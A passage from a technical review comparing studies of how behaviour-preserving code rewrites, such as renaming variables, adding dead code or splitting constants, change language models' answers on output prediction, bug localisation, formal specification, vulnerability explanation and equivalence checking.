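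If GPT-5 Nano was reasoning and GPT-5.2 was not, that would also explain why Nano, a smaller and older model, did better on every kind of changed question. That explanation is simpler than the one Spiess and colleagues suggest, which is that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it generalise better. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none", and GPT-5 Nano never accepts one. This suggests that Nano always does some reasoning.

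For now, GPT-5.2's 23-point fall is poor evidence about the effect of rewriting. Running the model again on the original and renamed programs, with both prompts and a stated reasoning effort, could cheaply settle whether rewriting caused the fall. Gemini 3 Pro's results don't have this problem, because it scored 99.42% on the original questions with the longer prompt. Its 3.5-point fall on restructured programs is statistically significant, but its 0.9-point fall on renamed ones is not.

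### More answers change than the scores suggest

All the results so far are net changes, in which losses and gains cancel. Chua and colleagues instead compared each answer about a variant with the answer about its original. They used seven models, four tasks and 11 rewrites. One of their CRUXEval examples shows how slight a rewrite can be:

```python
def f(lst):
    lst.clear()               # empty the list
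    for i in lst:
        if i == 3:
            return False      # rewritten as: return not True
    else:                     # runs if the loop ends without returning
        return True           # rewritten as: return not False
```

The list is always empty when the loop begins, so the function always returns `True`. Several models answered correctly for the original but answered `False` when `not False` replaced `True`.

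Across 147,935 pairs of questions, 14.8% of the answer pairs were inconsistent. The rate was 27.2% for writing code, 22.4% for multiple-choice questions about completing code, 19.0% for output prediction, and 6.7% for input prediction, where the model only had to judge whether a given input would produce a given output. The rate for output prediction varied little with the type of rewrite. It was 20.1% for changes to names and text, 18.5% for changes to logic, such as applying De Morgan's laws, and 16.9% for changes to loops.

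The models differed much more:

| Model | Inconsistent pairs | Accuracy on variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.7% | 71.9% |
| Codestral | 14.5% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 50.0% |

These figures cover all four tasks. GPT-5's rate was 12.6% for writing code, so its rate for the other three tasks together must have been below 2.9%.

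Chua and colleagues credit GPT-5's consistency to its ability to reason, although it ran with its reasoning effort set to "minimal". Its accuracy may be enough to explain the consistency, because a model that is right 96% of the time gives few wrong answers, so its answers have little room to vary. Wang's rule predicts that asking twice would produce disagreement on 4% of questions for GPT-5 and 25% for Llama. All seven models have inconsistency rates between 0.63 and 0.85 times their predicted rates, with GPT-5 in the middle at 0.73. The comparison is rough, because inconsistent pairs include different wrong answers and most of the models ran at temperature 0, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-5 is unusually stable for its accuracy.

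Answers flipped between right and wrong in 8.2% of all pairs, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The models were wrong about the original in 43,415 pairs and about the variant in 45,558. These figures imply that roughly 7,100 answers went from right to wrong and 5,000 from wrong to right. The contrast was largest for changes to names and text, which flipped 8.5% of answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Changes to logic flipped the same share and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

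Chua and colleagues found more wrong answers about variants than about the original programs, which supports the claim that the rewrites made answers wrong slightly more often than they corrected them. It does not support their stronger conclusion that the rewrites caused the inconsistencies. They did not measure the noise floor by repeating the original questions, so nobody can tell how many of the 12,000 flips would have happened without the rewrites.

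Even the group of changes to names and text combines random names, generic names such as `var1`, and a rewrite that only swaps single and double quotation marks. The quotation-mark rewrite comes close to being an edit that should not matter, so its separate rate for output prediction would be a useful control for the two kinds of renaming.

In a smaller experiment, Chua and colleagues applied two rewrites at once, choosing from random renaming, constant splitting and loop conversion. For output prediction on CRUXEval, inconsistency rose from 34.2% with one rewrite to 47.9% with two, while accuracy fell only from 49.0% to 47.1%. The two groups are not perfectly matched, because different programs can take different rewrites, but again many more answers changed than one would expect from the accuracy scores.

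### Why the studies disagree about the same models

The table below gives results for models that appear in more than one study and for the models most closely related to them. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Study | Model | Rewrite | Measure | Prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiess and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Renaming, CRUXEval | Net change | Answer only | −3.3 |
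| Lam and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Renaming, CRUXEval | Net change | Answer only | +0.1 |
| Lam and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Renaming, LiveCodeBench | Net change | Answer only | −4.3 |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 11 rewrites, four tasks | Inconsistent pairs | Varies by task | 21.2% |
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-4o | Renaming, CRUXEval | Net change | Answer only | −2.7 |
| Lam and colleagues | GPT-4o | Renaming, LiveCodeBench | Net change | Answer only | −9.6 |
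| Lam and colleagues | GPT-4o | Three combined, both benchmarks | Net change | Answer only | −13.6 |
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-4o | 11 rewrites, four tasks | Inconsistent pairs | Varies by task | 18.2% |
| Chua and colleagues | GPT-5 | 11 rewrites, four tasks | Inconsistent pairs | Varies by task, minimal reasoning | 2.9% |
| Spiess and colleagues | GPT-5 Nano | Restructuring, CRUXEval | Net change | Answer only, default reasoning | −9.3 |
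| Spiess and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Renaming, CRUXEval | Net change | Answer only, reasoning probably off | −23.5 (doubtful) |
| Spiess and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Renaming, CRUXEval | Net change | Answer only, default reasoning | −0.9 |
| Spiess and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Restructuring, CRUXEval | Net change | Answer only, default reasoning | −3.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B looks almost perfectly stable in one row and unstable in another, mostly because the rows use different measures. Chua and colleagues count changes between right and wrong answers that would cancel out in a net change. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another, and a model that gets half or more of its answers wrong has many chances to make these.

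The difference between −3.3 and +0.1 for the same model, benchmark and type of rewrite has other possible causes. The new names differed in kind, and a familiar name with the wrong meaning may cause more errors than a placeholder. Lam and colleagues also averaged three answers at a low temperature. Both figures are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

For GPT-4o, the effect of renaming depends most on the benchmark. Renaming lowered its score by 2.7 points on CRUXEval and 9.6 on LiveCodeBench, with the same prompt, settings and kind of placeholder. A study that reported only one of these numbers would mislead readers about how much the model relies on names.

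The results for Gemini 3 are the hardest to reconcile. In the Oxford study it lost 32 points after renaming on LiveCodeBench, while Spiess and colleagues found a loss of 0.9 points on CRUXEval. The more informative names in LiveCodeBench could explain some of that difference, but not why Gemini 3 scored 76.8% on the unmodified CRUXEval programs in the Oxford study and 99.24% in the other. This 22-point gap on identical programs is larger than almost any effect of rewriting in the table, and it must come from how the researchers ran or scored the model. Any comparison of robustness between studies has to allow for differences of that size, so only a fall measured within one study, with the same prompt and settings before and after the rewrite, is informative.

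The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. OpenAI has released several generations since then, and its current developer guide is *Using GPT-6.2*. Results for older models don't reliably predict how often today's models change their answers, particularly because Gemini 3 Pro already made so few mistakes on CRUXEval that the benchmark left little room to measure a difference.

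## Why do some rewrites change answers more than others, and what reduces the effect?

A rewrite can remove a hint, add steps for the model to work through, or make a memorised program harder to recognise. Most rewrites do more than one of these, so we can't tell the cause of a drop in accuracy from its size. Experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that names matter most where they are informative, and that extra calculation can reduce accuracy more than a new name does. Letting a model write out its working prevents much of the drop in most models.

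### Names as hints

Lam and colleagues found that renaming lowers performance over three times as much on LiveCodeBench, which has descriptive function names, as on CRUXEval. This is the simplest evidence that names act as hints, but these two main benchmarks also differ in the complexity of their programs and in how likely those programs are to have been in a model's training data.

Dead code lowers scores about twice as much on CRUXEval as on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues suspect that this is because LiveCodeBench's informative names also help a model ignore irrelevant code. If so, dead code should do much more harm on LiveCodeBench once renaming has removed those names, but it does hardly any more. Applying renaming, reworded conditions and dead code together lowers scores by 1.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects on LiveCodeBench, and by 1.3 points more on CRUXEval.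 Dead code may instead do more harm on CRUXEval because the functions are short, so the inserted code makes up a larger share of each one.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, changed only names and found larger losses. Accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, and from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a collection of Python classes with descriptive names. At least one of three answers was right for 97.9% of the original LiveCodeBench programs, so nearly all the errors were occasional slips. After renaming, this fell to 80.1%, so all three answers were wrong for about a fifth of the programs, which ordinary variation between answers can't easily explain.

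It is less clear how the names had helped. The typical variable name in LiveCodeBench has only about two characters, too short to reveal much. When Le and colleagues had four models summarise contest programs, renaming lowered summary quality by only about 3 points on average, so the models could usually still identify a program's purpose. Le and colleagues conclude that models use names as cues to retrieve memorised patterns, which would fit both results. However, some of their new names are deliberately misleading, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, and the figures above don't separate these from neutral ones.

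*Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes names most thoroughly. Its benchmark, TF-Bench, tests whether a model can work out a function's type, instead of its output. A function's type specifies what kinds of value it accepts and returns. For example, in the programming language Haskell, the function `not` turns true into false and false into true, and its type is `Bool -> Bool`. TF-Bench contains 188 functions from Haskell's standard library. Each question supplies the function's code and the types of everything it calls, so the answer follows by logic alone. A second version replaces every meaningful name, including the names of types, with a neutral label, so the answer for `not` becomes something like `T1 -> T1`.

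On this second version, scores fell from 90.4% to 55.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 81.9% to 52.7% for OpenAI's o3, and from 84.6% to 38.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

These drops are much larger than most of those from renaming in output prediction. Python tests rename what the programmer defined but leave built-in operations such as `len` and `append` alone, while TF-Bench renames the standard library. That library is also so widely published that a model may remember the type of `not`. The results show how much models can gain from familiar names that almost give the answer away, but they are a poor guide to how often renaming a variable changes a predicted output.

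In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models* (2026), models still recognised most of the well-known algorithms tested, such as particular sorting methods, after random names had replaced the original ones. Precision sometimes improved, perhaps because a function called `sort` no longer misled a model looking for one specific sorting method.

### More to work through

Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions in each run of a program. Each pass through a loop and each condition checked counts as one decision, so running the even-number function from earlier on a list of four numbers involves eight decisions. Average accuracy across 14 models was 58.5% on runs with at most one decision and 33.7% on runs with more than 27.

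The decline between those two extremes is uneven. Accuracy is down to 47% at four decisions, stays between about 45% and 48% up to 27 decisions, and then drops again. The last group contains only 75 programs, which may also be harder in other ways. The overall relationship is weak. In a random pair of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one comes from the run with fewer decisions only about 56% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did better on runs with more decisions, but its accuracy implies only about 50 errors in total, so a few unusual programs could explain this result.

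This comparison is also between different programs, while a rewrite changes a single program. The rewrite often adds work that a count of decisions leaves out, such as tracking the index in a converted loop.

A more direct comparison comes from Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark (Still) Useful?*, who applied several single rewrites to CRUXEval. The table averages their results for seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba:

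| Rewrite | Example | Programs it applies to | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | `lst` becomes `var1` | 785 | −1.7 |
| Padded conditions | `i == 3` becomes `i == 3 and ((8 > 6) or (8 < 6))` | 374 | −2.4 or −3.1 |
| Loop conversion | `for` becomes `while` | 306 | −7.0 |
| Constant splitting | `5` becomes `7 - 2` | 455 | −18.5 |

(Padded conditions have two figures because the paper gives inconsistent results for GPT-4o mini.)

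The renaming figure is reliable because renaming applies to nearly all 800 programs, and the figure agrees with the 2 to 3 points found in other studies. The other figures are less reliable because Guan and colleagues compared the variants with a baseline for the whole benchmark, and programs with loops or whole numbers may have been harder even before they were rewritten.

That is unlikely to explain the entire effect of splitting constants. DeepSeek-V3 scored 65.8% on all 800 originals and 46.7% on the 455 variants. If the rewrite had not lowered accuracy, the model would have had to score about 47% on the 455 corresponding originals and 91% on the other 345, a remarkably large gap.

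Guan and colleagues also tested translation from Python to Java. In one set of 250 programs, constant splitting applied to 239. Even if the models had translated the other 11 correctly, splitting constants would still have lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by at least 7 points and GPT-4o mini's by at least 16.

An extra subtraction seems a small change to cause such a large loss, which is a reason to check whether the variants really behave like the originals. Guan and colleagues argue that the rewrite is safe because it replaces an integer with an expression of equal value. But this holds only if the tool adds brackets where Python needs them, as in the earlier example `n % (1 + 1)`.

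The number of steps can't fully explain the harm that rewrites do. In Lam and colleagues' study, dead code, which never runs and can be skipped, did about four times as much harm as reworded conditions, which have to be evaluated. Much of the difficulty seems to come from identifying which code can be ignored.

Models also differ in what makes a program hard for them. Among the 14 models that Spiess and colleagues tested, Nemotron 14B had the strongest tendency to fail on runs with more decisions. Its performance also dropped the most of any open model when the researchers restructured programs, though renaming had little effect on it.

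### Memory of published programs

To study recall of memorised answers, Guan and colleagues deliberately trained a small version of Qwen2.5-Coder on CRUXEval itself, which roughly tripled its score on the original questions. The training made almost no difference on variants that combined loop conversion, constant splitting and random names, which suggests that a memorised answer can become useless when the program's text changes enough.

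The training still helped somewhat on two other combinations of rewrites, so a model whose score drops little after a rewrite may still have been trained on the benchmark. The experiment also does not show how much ordinary models have memorised, since few of them will have had such concentrated exposure.

Another way to test for recall is to keep the program and change the input, so that the published answer no longer applies. When Spiess and colleagues did this, the accuracy of 11 open models fell by 1.1 points on average, compared with about 3 points after renaming. Unless the new inputs were easier, memory of particular answers explains only a small part of these models' mistakes on renamed programs. Familiarity with the programs could still matter, because this test left their text unchanged.

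The remaining approach compares old programs with new ones. DeepSeek's coding model did much worse on contest problems published after August 2023. This suggests that it recalled older problems, although the newer ones may also have been harder. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the model's sensitivity to rewrites came from memory.

Models can also rely on learned associations about what code in a language usually means. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) leaves each program's text unchanged but supplies altered rules for what the language means. A model that relies on its usual associations will answer as if the rules had not changed. Behaviour-preserving rewrites can't detect this reliance, because every symbol keeps its usual meaning.

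### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (28 or 32 in the small models discussed below). Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, those activations carried information that affected the answer.

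Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study how four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predict a program's output. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made versions in which a name or comment contradicted the code, for example by using "odd" where the code tested for even numbers. All four models often gave the output that the misleading word implied.

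Patching showed that the information that swayed the answer was at the changed word in the early layers, at a few tokens further on in the middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in the later layers. The researchers kept only examples in which the conflict affected at least one of the four models, so their error rates don't measure how common such failures are. They also tested false information rather than neutral new names.

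The closest mechanistic evidence on neutral changes concerns mathematics. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, gave three small models 677 school arithmetic problems and a reworded version of each. About half of the rewordings changed the characters' names, and the rest changed how numbers appeared, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The table gives the share of problems that a model got right originally and wrong after the change:

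| Model | New names | New number format | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These losses are very large for such slight changes. Marking errors could explain part of the effect of number formats, if a model copied the new format and wrote "18 dollars" where the marking program accepted only "18". Han and colleagues count only losses, so the table leaves out any answers that improved.

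They then looked for where the two runs began to differ. At each layer, they translated the activations into the token the model would have produced if it had stopped there. In all three models, the runs diverged about two layers earlier, on average, when the answer flipped than when it didn't. The later layers kept the difference small in stable cases, but it grew in flipped cases.

Patching in activations from the original problem restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama, 3 of 60 for Mistral and none for Qwen. Han and colleagues conclude that failures in Llama pass through a few identifiable layers, while those in the other two models are spread out. The low figures could also result from misaligned tokens. "$5" and "5 dollars" may contain different numbers of tokens, which shifts everything after them, so a copied activation can land on the wrong word. Abdelsalam and colleagues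 avoided this by using only changes that kept the token count the same in all four of their models.

Han and colleagues tried to repair failures by retraining selected layers or adding a correction to the activations, but the best method fixed only 12.2% of failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) traces errors caused by irrelevant details in arithmetic problems but leaves repair to later work.

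Evidence suggests that renaming a variable doesn't erase a model's internal record of what it does. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) used a simple classifier to detect a variable's role, such as stepping through a series of values, from a model's activations. Given one variable with the role and one without it, the classifier ranked them correctly about 88% of the time after renaming, at most 1.7 percentage points less often than before. A classifier given only the names dropped from 60% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The test renamed only the variable being classified and left other names and comments in place. Even if the information is present, the model may not use it when predicting an output.

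### Letting the model write out its working

Most of the losses in Lam and colleagues' study come from direct answering. They also asked the same 17 models to reason step by step. The table compares the two methods on programs that combine renaming, reworded conditions and dead code. The falls are relative to each model's score on the original programs.

| Model | Direct: original score | Direct: relative fall | Step by step: original score | Step by step: relative fall |
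|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 19.7% | 91.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% | 22.2% | 86.0% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 21.4% | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | 24.0% | 82.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 22.3% | 44.7% | 27.6% |
| Average of 17 models | | 24.6% | | 14.6% |

For GPT-4o, the fall shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 4.5. We would expect this if much of the harm comes from extra work, because a model that writes down intermediate values doesn't have to reach the output in one go. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the table, became more accurate overall but lost a larger share of its right answers, perhaps because it made mistakes in the additional steps.

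Step-by-step reasoning also made instructions more effective. Telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore false comments in LiveCodeBench programs raised its score from 39.7% to 41.8% when it answered directly, and from 70.2% to 82.1% when it reasoned step by step.

Three models trained to reason at length before answering did even better: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They scored between 93% and 100% on the originals and lost at most 1.8 points under the combined rewrites. Their reasoning traces became 1.5 to 2.4 times as long.

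Lam and colleagues' headline figure, that reasoning traces become 2 to 3 times as long, fits the comments with false hints about the result better than it fits the rewrites. When LiveCodeBench programs contained such hints, DeepSeek-R1's average trace grew from 906 tokens to 2,597, but its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. More reasoning increased the loss for o3-mini, whose accuracy fell by 19.6 points at its low effort setting and by 28.4 points at its high one.

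In 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, a false hint sent QwQ-32B into a loop of more than 32,000 tokens. In the case Lam and colleagues describe in detail, the model first derived the right output, then brought up the conflicting hint, rechecked its work repeatedly, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times. These failures are a drawback of long reasoning, but false statements about the program caused them, not rewrites of its code.

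Written reasoning makes predictions steadier while the model still works out the answer itself. Some of that steadiness comes from higher accuracy. Under Wang's rule for repeated answers, GPT-4o, if asked twice about an unchanged program, should flip its answer on about 21% of questions at its direct-answering score, but on only 8% at its step-by-step score. Lam and colleagues report net changes, which can also hide flips. On the logic puzzles of Thatikonda and colleagues, models flipped answers even though they reasoned in writing.

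Training a model to reason doesn't always reduce the drop in its score either. DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on a larger model's reasoning. In Spiess and colleagues' tests, it scored far higher on CRUXEval than the original Llama, but its score fell slightly more after renaming.

He and colleagues argue that reasoning helps most when names are absent. Turning on reasoning in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its TF-Bench score by 5 points with ordinary names and by 21 points without them. However, the model had far more errors to correct without names. Measured by the share of errors removed, reasoning still helped Gemini more without names (30%, against 24% with them), but it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet less (17% against 22%) and Alibaba's Qwen3 less (13% against 32%).

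### Training on execution and on rewrites

If models make mistakes because they have seen far more code than records of code running, training on such records should help. SemCoder, from the Oxford study, was trained partly on them, and more recent projects use them on a much larger scale. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages. The traces record which branches each program took and how its variables changed. *CodeAlchemy* ran every program three times and discarded those with empty or inconsistent traces.

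*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) used a language model to turn traces into about 80 million ordinary prose descriptions of Python functions running. It trained a model on these descriptions, then rewarded the model for predicting outputs correctly.

Training of this kind changes the model itself, so any gain in stability would be in the model's own predictions. SemCoder's results are not very encouraging, though. In the 2025 figures from the Oxford study, the five rewrites lowered its LiveCodeBench accuracy by about 2 points on average, the third-best result among six models. But it also had the largest portfolio gain of any model. Whether chance or the rewrites caused that gain, learning from traces had not made SemCoder's answers consistent.

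Training on rewritten programs addresses the problem more directly. *SemRep* (2026) trains a model on behaviour-preserving transformations, which might teach it to convert unfamiliar code into a standard form or to recognise that two versions are equivalent. *SemRep* tests robustness on code editing, so it doesn't establish that output predictions become more stable. A convincing test would also need rewrites the model hadn't seen in training, because a model could learn to handle `for`-to-`while` conversions and still fail on split constants.

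The subject of a model's training may also matter. He et al. compared models before and after further training on mathematics or code. All three models trained further on mathematics gained between 7 and 12 points of accuracy on the name-free version of TF-Bench, more than they gained on the ordinary version. The results for code were mixed. Codestral, a coding model, scored 2.1 points higher than its Mistral counterpart on the ordinary version but 8.5 points lower on the name-free one. This may mean that code training encourages reliance on names. However, three mathematical models are too few to settle whether the subject of training matters, and accuracy on the ordinary version had less room to rise.

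### Voting and running the code

Another remedy is to ask the model about several variants of the program and take the most common answer. The individual predictions still vary as much as before, but the final answer is more stable because it no longer depends on one version of the text.

*Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) gives an arithmetic example of why this might help. Jenna has four roommates, and they share a $100 monthly electricity bill equally. How much does each person pay in a year? The right answer is $240, because five people share the bill, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo usually answered $300. Another wording has Jenna living "with 4 other people", which makes the fifth person harder to overlook. This is one of several problems in the paper whose success rate differs substantially between wordings.

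Voting can also make a model less accurate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right output for each of 11 variants, independently, and that its wrong answers are all the same. The majority answer will then be right about 75% of the time. If the model's chance is only 40%, the majority answer will be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking once.

Voting can't score higher than the portfolio score, because a vote can't succeed if every version gets a wrong answer. To tell whether the variants themselves improve either score, researchers would need to compare the results with those from the same number of answers to the unchanged program.

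Running the code removes the need for a model's prediction, so how the program looks no longer affects the answer. This is the obvious choice for a programmer or coding agent that can run the program safely. Someone still has to read the program if it is incomplete, needs unavailable data or services, or could do harm when run.

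## Does the same instability appear in bug finding and equivalence checking?

Models also change their answers about rewritten programs when the task is to find a bug, write a formal specification or explain a security flaw. The reported effects range from no change to failure on 78% of the cases that models had got right before the rewrite. Much of this variation comes from differences in task difficulty and in how researchers count failures, so the figures are not directly comparable.

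### Finding a planted bug

In fault localisation, a model has to name the line of a program that contains a bug. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, planted one-line bugs in 1,307 Java and Python programs. They gave each program to ten models, with a description of what it should do. Whenever a model named the right line, they rewrote that program and asked the same model again. The second answer was wrong in 78% of cases.

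One example from Haroon and colleagues is a program that places n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none can attack another. The planted bug made a check along one diagonal stop a row too early, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found it. They then renamed `solveNQueens` to `howManyQueens` and `board` to `final_result`, and added a comment wrongly describing the function as a count of queens. After these changes, Claude identified a different line as faulty, one that adds an empty list to the results.

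The 78% is a loss rate, and Haroon and colleagues don't report a noise floor to compare it with. GPT-4o initially found between 17% and 33% of the bugs, depending on the language and the type of bug. At that accuracy, Wang's rule for repeated answers predicts that it would lose about 34% to 42% of its successes even without a rewrite. The rule never predicts a loss above 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the 78%, but it could explain a large part.

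The figure also combines results from neutral rewrites with results from rewrites that introduce false information. Models found 29% of the bugs again after misleading renaming, 26% after false comments were added and 20% after dead code was added.

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, ran a similar test in October 2026 and found almost no effect. They planted 610 bugs in 144 short solutions to LeetCode problems and applied five different sets of rewrites. OpenAI's Luna 6 and Sol 6.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 had to find each bug by reading alone:

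| Model | Bugs found, original | Bugs found, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Daxerer and colleagues suggest three reasons why the earlier study found much larger losses: it counted only programs that the model had already solved, its programs averaged 250 lines, and its models were older. The first reason can't explain much of the difference. If we count only bugs that a model found both times in the original program, and only the two most harmful sets of rewrites, the published counts give a loss rate of about 4% for Luna 6 and 3% for Qwen 3.8. Program length and model age are more likely explanations, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate their effects.

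Renaming and dead code changed accuracy by no more than a point, while restructured loops and conditions lowered it by up to 3.8 points. In about 70% of the new errors after restructuring, the model identified a condition containing a double negation as the bug, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Some of the planted bugs added or removed a `not`, and the prompt stated that the program contained one bug, so a pointless double negation looked like the bug. Output prediction doesn't have this problem, because the model isn't told that the program contains a mistake.

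Strict scoring can also exaggerate the effect. Some rewrites split the faulty statement across several lines, so a model might name a neighbouring line of the same statement. If Daxerer and colleagues had accepted only the exact line, Luna 6 would have fallen by 8.8 points instead of 1.5. They checked 135 of the answers that only their more lenient rule accepted, and in 133 the model had explained the bug correctly. Haroon and colleagues' rewrites don't split statements, so this problem can't account for their 78%.

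When the models could run the program, the difference between original and rewritten programs almost disappeared. The models usually ran a short script rather than stepping through the code in a debugger.

### Writing a formal specification

A formal specification describes what a program guarantees in a logical language. For a Java method that starts with `num` and adds 2 to it `t` times, the main guarantee is `\result == num + 2*t`. The model must also specify which inputs are small enough to avoid overflow and what remains true on every pass through the loop. A verification tool then tries to prove these statements for every permitted input.

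Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, tested three models on this task with original Java programs and 1,794 rewritten versions. Their "flip rate" of 27% to 39% counts only successes that became failures, so it is a loss rate in this report's terms. The last column below applies Wang's rule to each model's original success rate.

| Model | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Loss rate | Loss rate expected by chance |
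|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% | 44% |

Claude's loss rate of 39% and its net fall of 1.7 points describe the same results. Suppose that it tries 1,000 programs and succeeds on 100. After the rewrite it loses 39 of those successes, which leaves 61. To finish with 83, it must also succeed on 22 programs that it failed before. The loss rate is therefore 39 out of 100, but the net fall is only 17 out of 1,000. The rarer success is, the further apart the two figures can be. (The calculation assumes that the original and rewritten scores cover matching programs.)

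The losses are also smaller than Wang's rule predicts for two attempts at the same program. Le-Cong and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and don't report repeated attempts at the original programs. Success fell for all three models, which suggests the rewrites did some harm. But the high loss rates are not good evidence for Le-Cong and colleagues' conclusion that the models depend on "syntactic patterns".

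When the tool proves the specification for the original program but not the one for the rewritten program, the new specification may still be correct. The tool proved 10.9% of GPT-4o's specifications for rewritten programs and rejected 64.1%, which leaves 25% undecided. Some rewrites might make a correct specification harder for the tool to prove.

### Explaining a security flaw

The evidence of harm is stronger for vulnerability reports, in which a model has to decide whether a program has a security flaw and explain its cause. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 100 programs from Juliet, a collection of small test programs with known flaws. After removing comments and names that gave the answer away, they rewrote the programs using 26 kinds of transformation, including renaming and adding dead code, but left the lines responsible for each flaw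 unchanged.

GPT-5 compared each explanation with the known cause. In a separate check on real-world code, its judgments matched those of human experts about 95% of the time. With the basic prompt, the models received only the code. The guided prompt also named the type of flaw to look for. These are averages across the ten models:

| Prompt | Flaws correctly explained, original | Flaws correctly explained, rewritten | Combined score, original | Combined score, rewritten |
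|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 56% | 25% | 53.5 | 26.8 |
| Guided | 64% | 47% | 62.0 | 47.5 |

The combined score, known as F1, also penalises false alarms. It fell by 26.7 and 14.5 percentage points, which Lu and colleagues report as percentages. With the basic prompt, the rewrites halved the score.

These are net changes, so losses and gains from ordinary variation should largely cancel. All ten models also did worse on the rewritten programs when given the basic prompt, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The published percentages imply that the original set had 50 flawed programs and the rewritten set had 52, but two extra programs could not cause a fall of this size.

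The rewritten programs may be harder to follow, so reliance on irrelevant features of the text, the cause Lu and colleagues propose, may not explain the whole fall. Naming the type of flaw in the prompt roughly halved the fall, so part of the difficulty seems to be knowing what to look for. With this guided prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly explained 73% of the flaws in rewritten programs, compared with only 23% with the basic prompt. Claude Sonnet 4, also given the guided prompt, improved from 52% on the original programs to 79% on the rewritten ones, and its explanations showed that it had recognised the inserted changes.

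### Asking whether two programs are equivalent

A researcher can show the model two programs and ask whether they behave the same, rather than compare its answers about each one. Early models were very poor at this. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) introduced SeqCoBench, a benchmark made by editing short Python programs. Some edits preserve behaviour, such as converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop, while others change it with very little new text, such as replacing `+` with `-`.

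The models rated how likely each pair was to be equivalent, and Maveli and colleagues used average precision to measure how well the ratings ranked equivalent pairs above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about 42, the percentage of test pairs that are equivalent. The best method that compared only the programs' text scored 55. Seven of the eight language models scored lower, between 34 and 51. The eighth, CodeLlama 13B, scored 71, but the larger CodeLlama 34B scored only 47, so scores didn't improve steadily with size.

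*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) also found that simple edits made models considerably worse at judging whether two programs are equivalent, but further training on edited programs helped.

The basic question is much easier for more recent models. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five edits to each short Python program, with at most one edit changing its behaviour, and ran the program's tests after every edit. They then asked five models, released in 2024 and 2025, whether the original and edited programs were equivalent, which edit had changed the behaviour, and what sequence of edits had produced the edited program. All the models reasoned step by step.

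| Model | Equivalence judged correctly | Harmful edit named | Full sequence rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
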